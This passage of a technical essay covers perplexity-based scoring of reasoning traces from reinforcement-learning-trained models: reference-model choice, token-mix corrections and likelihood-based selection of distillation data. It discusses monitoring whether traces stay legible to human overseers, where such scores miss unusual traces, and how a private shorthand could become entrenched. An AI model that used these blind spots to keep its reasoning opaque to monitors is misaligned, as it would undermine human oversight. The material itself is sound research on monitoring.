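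The perplexity peaks that the marking rule misses could easily be larger than the ones it flags. If ordinary tokens each have a surprisal of 0.3 nats, a window of them has a perplexity of 1.35. One "wait" with a surprisal of 6 nats raises that to 1.70, while a new six-digit number, split into single digits, would instead raise it to 2.18. The rule would flag the window with "wait" and ignore the one with the number.

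### When the mix changes

A trace's perplexity depends on how many words, symbols and numerals it contains, because their average surprisals differ. Suppose a policy solves 3x + 7 = 22 by writing "Subtract 7 from both sides, so 3x = 15. Divide both sides by 3, so x = 5." This is 24 tokens, counting each word, symbol and digit as one. Later in training, the policy adds a check, "Check: 3 × 5 + 7 = 15 + 7 = 22." The surprisals below are invented and stay the same in both versions.

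| Kind of token | Average surprisal (nats) | Tokens without the check | Tokens with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 1.2 | 10 | 11 |
| Symbols and punctuation | 0.2 | 8 | 15 |
| Numerals | 0.3 | 6 | 14 |
| Total | | 24 | 40 |

Without the check, the total is 15.4 nats, the average 0.64 and the perplexity 1.90. With it, the total is 20.4 nats, the average 0.51 and the perplexity 1.67. The original two sentences haven't changed and the new one is just as easy to read, but perplexity has dropped by 12 per cent.

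The mix can also raise perplexity. If the policy had instead added a random six-digit number to the first version, the average would have risen to 0.97 nats and the perplexity to 2.65. A normal range based on traces full of routine algebra could then flag a clear trace about factoring large numbers.

### Correcting for the mix

**Scoring each class of token separately** fully solves the problem in this example, because the three class averages are the same in both versions. The reference model still processes the whole trace, and the program then sorts the surprisals by class. The class averages can be combined into a single figure using fixed weights. With the first version's class shares as the weights, both versions have a perplexity of 1.90.

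Tokens can be hard to assign to classes. A single token may contain a bracket and a letter, and "for" is an English word in one line and a Python keyword in the next. The average perplexity for words also depends on how often the policy changes direction while reasoning. If it learns to write "wait" more often, that average may rise even though every sentence is ordinary English, so it helps to report common connecting words separately from other words.

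Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that these categories stay useful during training. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with reinforcement learning, then used both the base and final models to measure entropy at each position in the final model's responses. The two sets of positions in the top fifth by entropy overlapped by 86.67 per cent. Entropy changed mostly at positions where it was already high, so a large change among connecting words might barely show in the overall average.

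**A matched technical baseline** compares traces with text that has a similar mix of prose and notation. The results of Rahman and colleagues suggest that StackOverflow discussions are a fairer comparison for a programming trace than novels are. For a training run, the obvious baseline is the policy's earlier traces on the same problems, but these may not have the same mix. The two versions of the algebra trace, for example, solve the same equation but have different perplexities. The shares of words, symbols and numerals would also have to match, which may leave few comparable traces if the policy has changed how it works through problems.

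The limits for an acceptable score should come from technical text too. *SynthCoder* (2025), which filters code for training, discards the lowest and highest 5 per cent by perplexity and sets those limits separately for each base model. The percentages are arbitrary, but basing the limits on code avoids excluding ordinary code because it scores differently from news articles.

When **masking numbers** in a reasoning trace, it is better to leave them in the text and omit only their surprisals from the average. Replacing each number with a placeholder before scoring would turn "17 × 23 = 391" into "0 × 0 = 0", and the reference model could no longer use the numbers to predict what follows. Wenzek and colleagues used placeholders when searching for duplicate paragraphs, where the exact values didn't matter.

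Masking numerals does little for the algebra example. Without them, the two versions have perplexities of 2.13 and 1.86, still a drop of about 12 per cent, because the check also adds symbols that are easy to predict. Masking helps mainly when traces contain many fresh numbers. It also hides some errors. If a policy wrote "17 × 23 = 397", a capable reference model would probably assign high surprisal to the last digit, but the masked score would leave that digit out.

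## Choosing the reference model

Separating words from numerals and symbols makes scores fairer, but the scores still depend on which model supplies the probabilities. Only the policy's earlier checkpoint directly tests whether a trace is close to how the model wrote before reinforcement learning. The other candidates are stand-ins for human writing or a human reader, and switching between them can reverse a conclusion.

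### The policy before reinforcement learning

If the reference model is the checkpoint where reinforcement learning started, it has the same habits the policy started with, so the score can't detect any strange habits the policy picked up before then.

A checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning may already write like a reasoning model. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou et al., 2026) traced the word "wait", which reasoning models write before reconsidering a step. OLMo-3, an open model with released intermediate checkpoints, wrote it 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a stage before reinforcement learning whose data included reasoning traces. In 17 of 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models without the word, it stayed nearly absent, although accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points across all 18.

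*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning for 300 steps. In traces written by the trained versions, the two models' next-token probabilities differed most at the first two tokens and were largely similar afterwards. OLMo-3's probability of beginning with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay" rose from 0.14 to 0.65 after training.

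This small change matters a lot for accuracy. Forcing the base model to begin that way raised its MATH-500 score from 42 to 78 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a version trained by reinforcement learning. But the change nearly vanishes in a per-token average. The logarithm of 0.65/0.14 is 1.5 nats, and responses with this opening averaged 6,700 tokens, so the change comes to 0.0002 nats per token. Longer training may alter more than the opening.

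The same study shows how much the reference model's training data determines what looks natural. "Okay" opens 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning traces in OLMo-3's mid-training data. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and repeated the mid-training. The probability of "Okay" in the opening fell from 0.15 to about 5 in ten million, so its surprisal rose from 1.9 to 14.5 nats.

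### Base models and chat models from other developers

An unrelated base model is the obvious stand-in for human writing, since it learned to predict text that is mostly from the web, but models with different names can be closely related. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) compares 1,018 models by the probabilities they assign to the same 10,000 texts, and models from one family tend to cluster. The estimated divergence between DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter base model and its chat version is about a quarter of the divergence between that base model and an early Mistral chat model. Models built for programming assign relatively high probabilities to text from GitHub and StackExchange, so they would give relatively low perplexity to a trace full of code.

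One way to choose the reference model is to take the one with the lowest perplexity on human text. *MOSAIC* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2024) does this for a detector that, like Binoculars, compares a text's actual surprisal with its expected surprisal. The chosen model supplies the probabilities for the expected value.

The same rule makes sense for a reference that represents human writing. The entropy of the human text is the same for every candidate, so the model with the lowest score in bits per byte also has the smallest divergence from human writing to the model. But the text has to be new to the candidates. The 10,000 texts in the mapping study came from the Pile collection, and models trained on the Pile predicted them better than their benchmark results would suggest. For reasoning traces, the best test material would be recent worked solutions written by people.

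Instruction tuning moves a model away from human writing. On human-written German text, Llama 2 7B had an average surprisal of 1.61 per token and its chat version 2.12. The chat version also did worse in the other four languages that Dubois and colleagues tested. When the chat version supplied the expected surprisal, their detector correctly ranked a random pair of human and ChatGPT texts 68 per cent of the time in German, compared with 92 per cent with the base model. In Russian, it was correct 43 per cent of the time with the chat version, which is worse than guessing, and 68 per cent with the base model.

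A chat model's typical error as a reference is to favor the orderly style it learned in tuning. It would probably assign high surprisal to a trace that drops an idea mid-sentence, as people do on scratch paper, and low surprisal to one that reads like a polished reply. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), a study of what smaller models learn from reasoning traces, uses base models partly to avoid this mismatch in style.

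### Small, simple and specialised references

A small, old model such as GPT-2 may be the best available proxy for an ordinary reader, because it predates nearly all AI-written text and small models predict human reading times better than large ones. It is a weaker proxy on technical content, because a model that can't multiply assigns low probability to correct products. A policy that starts to show more of its arithmetic may therefore look less natural.

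An n-gram model built from human text measures only how common short strings of words are in that text. It is therefore good at detecting odd phrases, as in the comparison of student essays with essays by recent models, but it also penalises formulas and specialist terms. It could fail to flag a trace that changed the subject in every sentence if each short phrase was common.

A model trained on people's worked solutions would match the subject best, but published solutions leave out most of the dead ends. Such a model would give high perplexity to a trace that explores and backtracks, even if the trace closely resembled someone thinking aloud. Training on a narrow collection also causes errors. For example, the model trained on ProofPile's papers and textbooks did badly on school word problems.

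Large recent models have the opposite problem, because they can adapt to a policy's habits while scoring its trace. *Knowing When to Teach* (2026) measures the gap between the log-probabilities that a teacher model and a student model assign to the student's own reasoning. The average gap generally shrinks as the text gets longer, and it shrinks sooner in languages with little training data. Part of this could come from a large initial gap that is averaged over more tokens as the text grows. But to the extent that the reference model adapts, strange wording raises surprisal mainly near the start of a trace. Comparing surprisal at matched positions helps with this, as it does with traces of different lengths.

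### AI-written text in newer references

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24 per cent of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. They used two detectors and corrected for the errors of both. One was Binoculars, so the estimate relies partly on perplexity. The share was only 11.6 per cent on the most central sites, so developers who favour those sites will collect less AI text.

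These figures cover all AI text, and the share made up of reasoning traces is unknown. Developers also put traces into training data deliberately, which probably matters more. The Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models that Kou and colleagues list hardly ever write "wait", but the Qwen3.5 base models write it between 0.93 and 1.96 times per 1,000 tokens. The base versions of SmolLM3 and MiMo, whose pretraining mixtures included reasoning data, write it 4.18 and 4.95 times per 1,000 tokens.

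In OLMo-3, "wait" became about 100 times as frequent during mid-training. If its probability rose by the same factor wherever it occurs in a trace, the surprisal of each occurrence would fall by 4.6 nats. At four occurrences per 1,000 tokens, this one word would lower average surprisal by 0.018 nats and perplexity by 1.8 per cent. The style of reasoning models includes many more such words.

Self-correction alone doesn't prove that a base model has trained on AI traces. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that OLMo-2-7B could reflect on reasoning in mathematics, code and other areas after only 198 billion tokens of training. A sudden rise in the use of a particular word between two training stages whose data are known is better evidence.

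References trained only on earlier text avoid the problem. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several, including ChronoGPT, with a checkpoint for each year from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT, with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. A cutoff at the end of 2021 would exclude nearly all AI-written web text. But TiMaGPT's models are as small as the smallest GPT-2, so they would share its weakness in technical content.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, went much further back, with a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. A reference this old penalises modern subjects. Talkie's only correct Python programs were one-liners or small changes to examples. Descriptions of historical events also took more bits per byte if the events happened after its cutoff, especially in the 1950s and 1960s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar rise for other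 historical models, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed comparatively flat. Even talkie contains some information from after its cutoff, including about the United Nations.

The project also trained a twin of talkie on modern web text, with the same architecture and amount of compute, which talkie-lm offers for controlled comparisons on its *talkie 13b* page. One could use both models to score a policy's traces and people's solutions to the same problems. Suppose the twin scores the human solutions 0.40 bits per byte lower than talkie does, and the traces 0.55 lower. Modern vocabulary would contribute to both gaps. If the traces don't use more of it than the human solutions do, the extra 0.15 would suggest that training on modern web text made the traces' style more predictable to the twin.

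### When several models score the same text

Changing the reference model often changes which of two texts scores as more natural. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) used 23 models to score text generated by 15 others, which had continued human passages from their first 20 tokens. OPT-125M consistently gave the machine text a higher average likelihood than the human text, while the larger OPT-6.7B usually gave the machine text a lower or similar likelihood.

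They attribute this to the relative sizes of the model that wrote the text and the model that scored it. Models assigned high likelihood to text from models at least as large as themselves, and lower likelihood to text from smaller ones. Scoring a 1-billion-parameter policy with a 30-billion-parameter reference could therefore give the opposite result from scoring a frontier model with a small reference. The results of Baidya and colleagues fit this pattern. All five of their references, none larger than 1.5 billion parameters, gave machine text lower perplexity than human text.

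More elaborate scores are also sensitive to the choice of model. Dubois and colleagues ran Binoculars with different pairings of four Falcon models. With the best pairing, Binoculars correctly ranked 97 per cent of random pairs of human and GPT-4 texts, but with the worst it ranked only 29 per cent correctly.

A reference model does not necessarily give its own traces the lowest score, because the score includes the entropy of the model that wrote the trace as well as that model's divergence from the reference. If the reference's own traces have an entropy of 0.6 nats per token and another model's have 0.3, the other model's traces will score lower whenever their divergence from the reference is below 0.3. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a trace resembles the reference's own writing.

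Whether human or machine text ranks as more natural changes with the reference model. The order of checkpoints within one training run may be more stable because their texts are more alike, but none of these studies tested this.

### The problem, the chat format and earlier turns

A reference model that isn't given the problem has to predict the problem's names and numbers in the trace without having seen them. *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* (2024) compares detectors with and without the original prompt. For every likelihood-based detector tested, including the prompt raised the chance of ranking a human and a machine text correctly by at least 10 percentage points. When the reference is an earlier checkpoint of the policy, it should get the same context the policy had, including any system prompt. Otherwise the estimated divergence will include the effect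 of the missing context.

Chat models are more sensitive to the surrounding format than base models. In *Glimpse* (2024), detection accuracy with GPT-4 as the scorer ranged from 0.73 with an empty prompt to 0.97 with a prompt that assigned the roles of assistant and user. The prompt had less effect on two older base models. A chat model would probably also score a trace differently if the trace appeared as the final answer instead of as reasoning. Base models avoid most of this sensitivity and can be given just the problem followed by the trace.

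Examples in the context change the probabilities the reference model assigns to a trace. Kou and colleagues found that the OLMo-3 base model generated "wait" about five times per 1,000 tokens on several mathematics benchmarks, but only 0.03 times per 1,000 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning whose standard prompt contains worked examples. The questions also differ, but examples without "wait" would make the word less likely, so a trace that uses it would probably have higher perplexity after them.

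If the context includes earlier conversation turns with traces by the same policy, the reference model can pick up that policy's abbreviations and recurring phrases, which makes the latest trace look more ordinary. Anyone measuring resemblance to human writing should therefore include the problem in the context but leave out the policy's earlier traces.

### Averaging several references

Since no reference is neutral, one option is to combine several. Dubois and colleagues' detector mixes the probabilities of four models, recalculating the weights at every token. On GPT-4 text, it ranked 95.5 per cent of pairs correctly using Llama 2 7B, its chat version and two related TowerBase models. Binoculars scored 96.9 per cent with the best pairing of those models but averaged only 72 per cent over all pairings, so mixing nearly matched the best pairing without the need to identify it in advance.

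Adding a model to a mixture doesn't always improve its score. A mixture of the two Llama models scored 90.2 per cent. Adding the smaller TowerBase model lowered the score to 89.8, while adding the larger one instead raised it to 95.6. Equal weights did worse than the calculated weights for every source of machine text. All the models must share a tokenizer, which excludes most combinations of unrelated models.

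Mixing the references' probabilities also works better for detection than for measuring naturalness. Suppose one reference has learned an AI phrase and gives its key word a probability of 0.5, while a clean reference gives it 0.001. An equal mixture gives it 0.25, a surprisal of 1.4 nats, so the contaminated reference almost entirely determines the result. Averaging the two surprisals gives 3.8 nats, which preserves more of the disagreement but still doesn't show its cause.

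The main objection to any average is that the references make the same mistakes. If each has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of k references has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Averaging over five reference models reduces the standard deviation of the error by 55 per cent if their errors are independent, but by only 8 per cent if the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8. Averaging over more models doesn't reduce any bias they all share.

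Studies of question answering suggest that models commonly share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate (84.3 per cent) than the best single model (90.5 per cent). *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found, in a small exploratory test, that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models shared some confident errors. These studies did not measure the probabilities models assign to wording, which could be more or less correlated than their errors. But Levine and colleagues point out that modern models are all closely related because they trained either on the web or on the output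 of models that did.

Averaging scores across reference models can reduce random differences between them, but it can't remove the effect of a common source of text. Choosing models with different weaknesses and reporting each score separately is more informative.

### Testing whether a conclusion survives

Suppose a developer finds that traces became less natural during training and wants to know whether this depends on the reference.

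1. **Choose references that could disagree.** A reasonable set is the policy before reinforcement learning, a recent base model from another family, and a base model trained only on text from before 2022. If the claim concerns ease of reading, a small model belongs in the set too.
2. **Test each reference on known cases.** It should give human solutions lower surprisal than copies with shuffled words or invented abbreviations. A reference that fails this test on technical text can't settle anything about traces.
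3. **Keep everything else fixed.** Every reference should score the same traces, on the same problems, with the same context. Scores in bits per byte allow comparison between tokenizers, and scoring the same stretch of each trace limits the effect of length.
4. **Calculate the change for each problem and reference.** Resampling the problems many times and recalculating the average change shows whether its direction is reliable.
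5. **Read the pattern of agreement.** If all the references point the same way, the conclusion doesn't depend on choosing one of them, though a bias they share could still explain it. If they disagree, the claim has to name the reference.

In this invented example, the scores are in bits per byte.

| Reference | Early traces | Late traces | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 0.46 | +0.06 |
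| Recent base model, another family | 0.48 | 0.47 | −0.01 |
| Base model, text before 2022 only | 0.60 | 0.68 | +0.08 |

The late traces are harder to predict for the earlier policy and the older model, but not for the recent base model. The traces may have moved towards a style that the recent model learned from AI-written text, or they may contain more difficult mathematics that only the recent model can predict well. Rescoring only the ordinary words would help separate these explanations. If the older model's score still rises and the recent model's doesn't, contamination from AI-written text becomes the likelier explanation.

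## Using likelihood to choose traces for training

Some developers already treat likelihood as a measure of naturalness. As in the study of step length, stronger models (the teachers) write solutions, and the developers train a small model (the student) on the ones with the highest average log-probability under the student.

When researchers use likelihood to choose training traces, the reference model should be the student, because the student has to learn from the text. They can also test the score directly by training one copy of the student on high-scoring solutions and another on low-scoring ones, then comparing their accuracy.

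### GRAPE

Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) proposed this rule, called GRAPE, in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*. They reason that a base model has learned from a vast range of text, while fine-tuning uses comparatively few examples. If those examples are very unlike what the model would write, training on them can make it forget skills or pick up accidental patterns. Solutions that are probable under the model should do less damage.

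In the first GRAPE experiment, several models wrote solutions to about 80,000 coding, mathematics and logic problems. Llama-3.1-8B reached an average accuracy of 41.5 per cent after training on the solutions GRAPE selected. It reached 38.8 per cent with solutions from the strongest teacher, Llama-3.1-405B, and 31.7 per cent with three times as many solutions picked at random. GRAPE also helped when all the candidate solutions came from one teacher.

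The rule fails at the extreme, though. Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on solutions by Llama-3.1-70B, and it scored 18.2 per cent on the MATH benchmark. They then trained a fresh copy of Mistral-7B on solutions written by the first trained model, and it scored 15.9 per cent. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety in the solutions.

### The reversal across teachers

GRAPE's first tests used fairly short answers. *The Signal Is in the Steps* (Just, Ko and Jia, 2025) tested the same score on reasoning traces of more than 12,000 tokens. All the candidate traces ended in the right answer, so they differed only in their reasoning and writing.

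Among solutions from the same teacher, those with higher log-probability were better for training. Just and colleagues split each teacher's solutions into thirds by average log-probability under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then trained a copy of that model on each third. With QwQ-32B as the teacher, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 32.0 per cent for the lowest third, 34.9 for the middle and 38.2 for the highest. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the teacher, the averages were 29.2, 33.8 and 36.8. The model had scored 35.3 before this training, so only the highest third improved it.

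The score failed when used to compare traces from different teachers. The next table shows the average log-probability of each teacher's traces under two students and each student's accuracy after training on them.

| Teacher | Score, 7B student | Accuracy, 7B student (%) | Score, 32B student | Accuracy, 32B student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −0.697 | 36.5 | −0.800 | 63.7 |
| QwQ-32B | −0.743 | 41.7 | −0.888 | 71.9 |
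| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.796 | 39.9 | −0.895 | 65.9 |

Choosing a teacher by score would have selected Qwen3-32B, whose traces scored highest but produced the least accurate students. The ranking by score wasn't the exact reverse of the ranking by accuracy, since QwQ-32B came second on score and first on accuracy.

Repetition explains part of this, since copied text is easy to predict. In one trace, the model worked out the answer 177 and then wrote it twice more. The student gave the last digit a probability of 16 per cent the first time, 90 per cent the second and 99.99 per cent the third. Just and colleagues found that distant context improved the student's predictions most for Qwen3-32B, whose traces they describe as verbose and repetitive.

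Averaging over tokens adds a second problem. They prove that in a long enough trace, small differences in style can outweigh large differences at the few tokens that carry the logic. Suppose a correct and an incorrect trace have the same length. The correct one is 2 nats more probable at each of the 20 tokens that carry the logic, but each of its other tokens is 0.01 nats less probable because its style is slightly less familiar. The incorrect trace has the higher average log-probability once the traces are longer than 4,020 tokens. The same arithmetic applies to perplexity under any reference model.

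### Scoring each step from its neighbours

Just and colleagues propose a local score instead. Another model divides the trace into steps, and the student then scores each step with only the problem and the k steps before it as context:

score of a step = (1/n) × Σ log p(token | problem, previous k steps, earlier tokens in this step)

where n is the number of tokens in the step. The trace's score is the plain average over its steps. A long step therefore counts no more than a short one. If a 10-token step has a total log-probability of −5 and a 40-token step has −8, the average per token is −0.26, but the average of the two step scores is −0.35.

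The short context matters as well. With a window of 5 to 25 per cent of the earlier steps, the local score ranked the three teachers correctly, with QwQ-32B first. As the window grew to 50 and 75 per cent, the ranking moved towards that of the global score, and Qwen3-32B was first again. The correct ranking is modest evidence, because a random ordering of three teachers would be right one time in six.

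A stronger test pooled all three teachers' traces and selected one for each of 817 problems.

| Selection rule | Accuracy, 7B student (%) | Accuracy, 32B student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.3 | 44.5 |
| Random | 40.7 | 65.1 |
| Highest global score | 41.2 | 63.2 |
| Lowest local score | 39.9 | 62.3 |
| Highest local score | 44.0 | 72.6 |

The 32B student scored 9.4 points higher when its training traces were chosen by the local score rather than the global score. Nearly four-fifths of that gain comes from three small benchmarks with 100 problems in total, on which the student solved 17 more. Averaging over eight sampled answers per problem still left a gap of 8 points, so the gain doesn't depend on one set of answers, but it might be smaller on other problems.

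Much of the local score's advantage may also come from choosing a better teacher more often. The global score selected a QwQ-32B trace for fewer than 9 per cent of the problems, while the local score selected one for 36 to 45 per cent. Training the 32B student on QwQ-32B's traces alone gave 71.9 per cent, almost as much as local selection from the whole pool.

Just and colleagues' broader explanation is that students learn reusable steps and recombine them. When they compared solutions to new contest problems with the training data, individual steps had much closer matches (an average similarity of 0.935) than whole solutions did (0.760). That fits their explanation, but short texts have fewer ways to differ, so some gap would appear however students learn. The local score still favours traces with longer steps, as Wang and colleagues found. It also can't check consistency over long distances,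 so steps that follow correctly from an early mistake may score well.

### Surprising, but among the likely options

Both scores are based on the assumption that more probable traces are better, at least once the context is right. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* challenges that assumption with a much larger experiment, in which five base models each trained on the traces of eleven teachers. Strong teachers didn't reliably produce strong students. Qwen-2.5-3B, for example, learned more from a teacher with 4 billion parameters than from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion.

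Here are the results for six of the teachers with Qwen-2.5-7B as the student, in order of average surprisal.

| Teacher | Average surprisal (nats) | Rank-Surprisal Ratio | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 3.09 | 47.6 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 3.08 | 48.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.65 | 2.89 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 2.95 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 3.00 | 47.8 |
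| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 3.83 | 42.7 |

The student's accuracy rises with the surprisal of its training traces and then falls, so traces of moderate surprisal work best. The student learns little from traces it could easily have written, and very unfamiliar ones are too hard for it to learn from.

The Rank-Surprisal Ratio is meant to find traces between those extremes. It divides a token's rank among the student's options by the token's surprisal. The GLTR detector also used rank. For example, a student about to start a sentence might give "Let" a probability of 0.55, "Suppose" 0.15 and an odd abbreviation 0.0005, which ranks 60th. "Suppose" is the second choice, although its surprisal of 1.9 nats is about three times that of "Let". It belongs to a style that the student can produce but seldom does. The ratios are 1.7 for "Let", 1.1 for "Suppose" and 7.9 for the abbreviation, so "Suppose" scores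 best because lower is better.

For a whole trace, the ratio is

RSR = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ surprisal

with both sums over all the tokens. Averaging the tokens' separate ratios would not work, because a token with a probability near 1 has a surprisal near 0 and its ratio explodes. In the experiments, such averages ran into the millions. The cap of 100 stops a few wildly improbable tokens from dominating the first sum.

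Across the eleven teachers, the ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' accuracy, ignoring the sign, compared with 0.49 for average surprisal and 0.51 for the local version. Lowering the cap to 50 cut the ratio's correlation to 0.70. The ratio was also the best rule for selecting one trace per problem from 33 candidates. Qwen-2.5-7B reached 53.2 per cent with it, compared with 46.4 for lowest surprisal and 45.7 for random choice.

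### Later results

*LARK* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares all these rules on another pool of 33 traces per problem from eleven teachers. Its own rule selects traces on which the student's training loss should fall fastest, as estimated from the student's predicted probabilities. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks after training on one trace per problem. A problem counts as solved if any of five attempts is right.

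| Selection rule | Qwen-2.5-7B (%) | Qwen-2.5-1.5B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.4 | 32.8 | 21.0 |
| GRAPE | 46.4 | 31.6 | 13.2 |
| Local score | 49.5 | 33.5 | 22.8 |
| Rank-Surprisal Ratio | 50.9 | 32.4 | 22.5 |
| LARK | 58.0 | 41.1 | 26.3 |

GRAPE did worse on average than random choice for all three students, but this is weaker evidence against using the global score on mixed sources than it appears, because the averages include GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question. Five random guesses would include the right option 76 per cent of the time, more than any of these students achieved, so the test is a poor measure of reasoning when one correct answer in five attempts is enough. On the three mathematics benchmarks alone, GRAPE beat random choice for Qwen-2.5-1.5B (27.8 against 25.6 per cent) and lost to it for Llama-3.2-3B (12.8 against 14.5).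 These results suggest that the global score is of little use in a mixed pool. LARK still came first for both students on mathematics.

LARK selected traces that were less predictable than the rest. Qwen-2.5-7B gave their tokens an average probability of 0.282, compared with 0.449 for the full pool, and when it was wrong, it tended to concentrate its probability on a few alternatives. This pattern supports the idea behind the Rank-Surprisal Ratio, even though the ratio barely beat random choice here.

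The studies disagree about which teachers are good. GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus were among the worst teachers for Qwen-2.5-7B in the Rank-Surprisal Ratio experiments, but Yu and colleagues found them among the best for the same student. Yu and colleagues' result comes from a single benchmark, again with five attempts, and allowing several attempts may reward a student for giving varied answers. Whatever the cause, a score's correlation with learning depends on how researchers measure learning.

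Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, used a single teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2. They took problems that the student sometimes got wrong, had the teacher write five corrections of one failed attempt at each, and discarded any with a wrong answer. They then kept the correction whose first eight sentences after the mistake had the highest average log-probability under the student.

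With Llama-3.1-8B as the student, this gave an average accuracy of 79.0 per cent, compared with 77.3 for scoring the whole correction and 76.6 for picking a correct one at random. Repeated training runs on a larger version of the data had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so the small advantage of whole-text scoring over random choice could be due to chance. Shorter windows of two or four sentences did no better than whole-text scoring, and accuracy fell gradually with longer ones. The choice of score mattered less than the instructions to the teacher. When Zhu and colleagues replaced prompts tailored to the student's kind of error with one general prompt, accuracy fell to 72.9 per cent.

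### What a student's accuracy can show

Accuracy is a more objective measure than most readability studies have. Researchers can count how many problems a student model solves after training, and they can vary only the rule for selecting traces while keeping the problems, the number of traces and the training method fixed. Ratings of text quality are much noisier, as the low agreement between raters of short continuations showed.

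But a trace that teaches a model well may not be one a person can follow. Just and colleagues made 10 or 15 passes over the selected traces in training, whereas a human monitor may read a trace once, under time pressure. A student model may learn from notation that would baffle the monitor. Conversely, a polished explanation can be a pleasure to read but leave out the false starts and checks that would teach a student how to recover from mistakes.

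*Answer-then-Edit* (2026) offers some evidence that traces can become less useful for training without becoming much less readable. It describes a way of editing a teacher's traces to make them less useful for distillation. ChatGPT-5.5-Instant was prompted to grade the traces on coherence, level of detail and smoothness of expression, and the edited traces scored at most 6.2 per cent below the originals. Because the grader was a model, this is indirect evidence about human readers. None of the selection experiments asked people to read the traces, so it would be a mistake to treat the moderate surprisal that suited Qwen-2.5-7B as a target for readable text.

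The difference between comparing traces from one source and comparing traces from several does carry over. Suppose one teacher's habit of restating results raises the average log-probability of all its traces by 0.2 nats per token, and a second teacher lacks the habit. If both teachers' traces would otherwise fall within the same 0.1-nat range, the first teacher's worst trace will score higher than the second teacher's best. Among the first teacher's traces, the 0.2 cancels and the remaining differences may be informative.

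The choice of reference may also matter less when all the traces come from one source. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) used students from several model families to score a teacher's attempts at each problem, saved during the teacher's reinforcement learning. The attempt most probable under the student was often among the most probable under the teacher. Agreement was highest for students from the teacher's own family and lowest for Gemma-2-2B.

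Traces that one checkpoint wrote for the same problem are close to a single source. Traces from the first and last checkpoints of a training run may not be, because a policy that has learned to restate its results or lay out its steps differently is effectively another teacher when the traces are scored. The score is therefore better suited to finding the oddest traces within a checkpoint than to deciding whether the policy writes more naturally at the end of training than at the start.

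## What happens to the score in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

In the experiments that have measured it, the perplexity of reasoning traces falls during reinforcement learning, with the model before training as the reference. This is the opposite of what one might expect if training makes traces stranger. Those experiments didn't test whether anyone could read the traces. The best-known reports of unreadable traces come from other models, and nobody seems to have measured the perplexity of those traces.

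### Traces become more probable under the base model

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) tracked perplexity during training in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 40,000 mathematics problems for 500 steps, using GRPO without a KL penalty. They then sampled 16 traces per problem on four benchmarks (MATH500, Minerva, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025) and measured the traces' perplexity under the model as it was before training. Traces from later checkpoints had progressively lower perplexity. The paper gives the perplexities only in plots and doesn't identify which model they come from, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

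Over the same training, the share of MATH500 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in a single attempt rose from 59.7 to 80.4 per cent. But the share it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell from 96.0 to 92.8 per cent, so its attempts had become less varied.

Nguyen and colleagues also made the opposite measurement, scoring the base model's original traces under the trained policy. Their perplexity rose, whether or not the answers were correct. These traces are a fixed set of texts, so the rise means that the policy had moved away from the base model, even though its own traces looked more ordinary to the base model than before. By the entropy-plus-divergence identity, that can happen only if the policy's entropy falls by more than its divergence from the base model rises. (The identity is exact for average surprisal and only approximate here, because the study averages the perplexities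 of individual traces.)

Perplexity falls because the policy learns from its own samples. Suppose it writes one correct solution 30 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent. Both earn the same reward, but the first comes up 30 times as often, so it gets about 30 times as much reinforcement and gradually displaces the second. An ideal KL penalty would preserve the 30-to-1 ratio, but these runs had none.

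This makes it hard for a private shorthand to get started, because training can rarely reward a style that the base model hardly ever uses. But if one did become the most common route to correct answers, the same process would entrench it.

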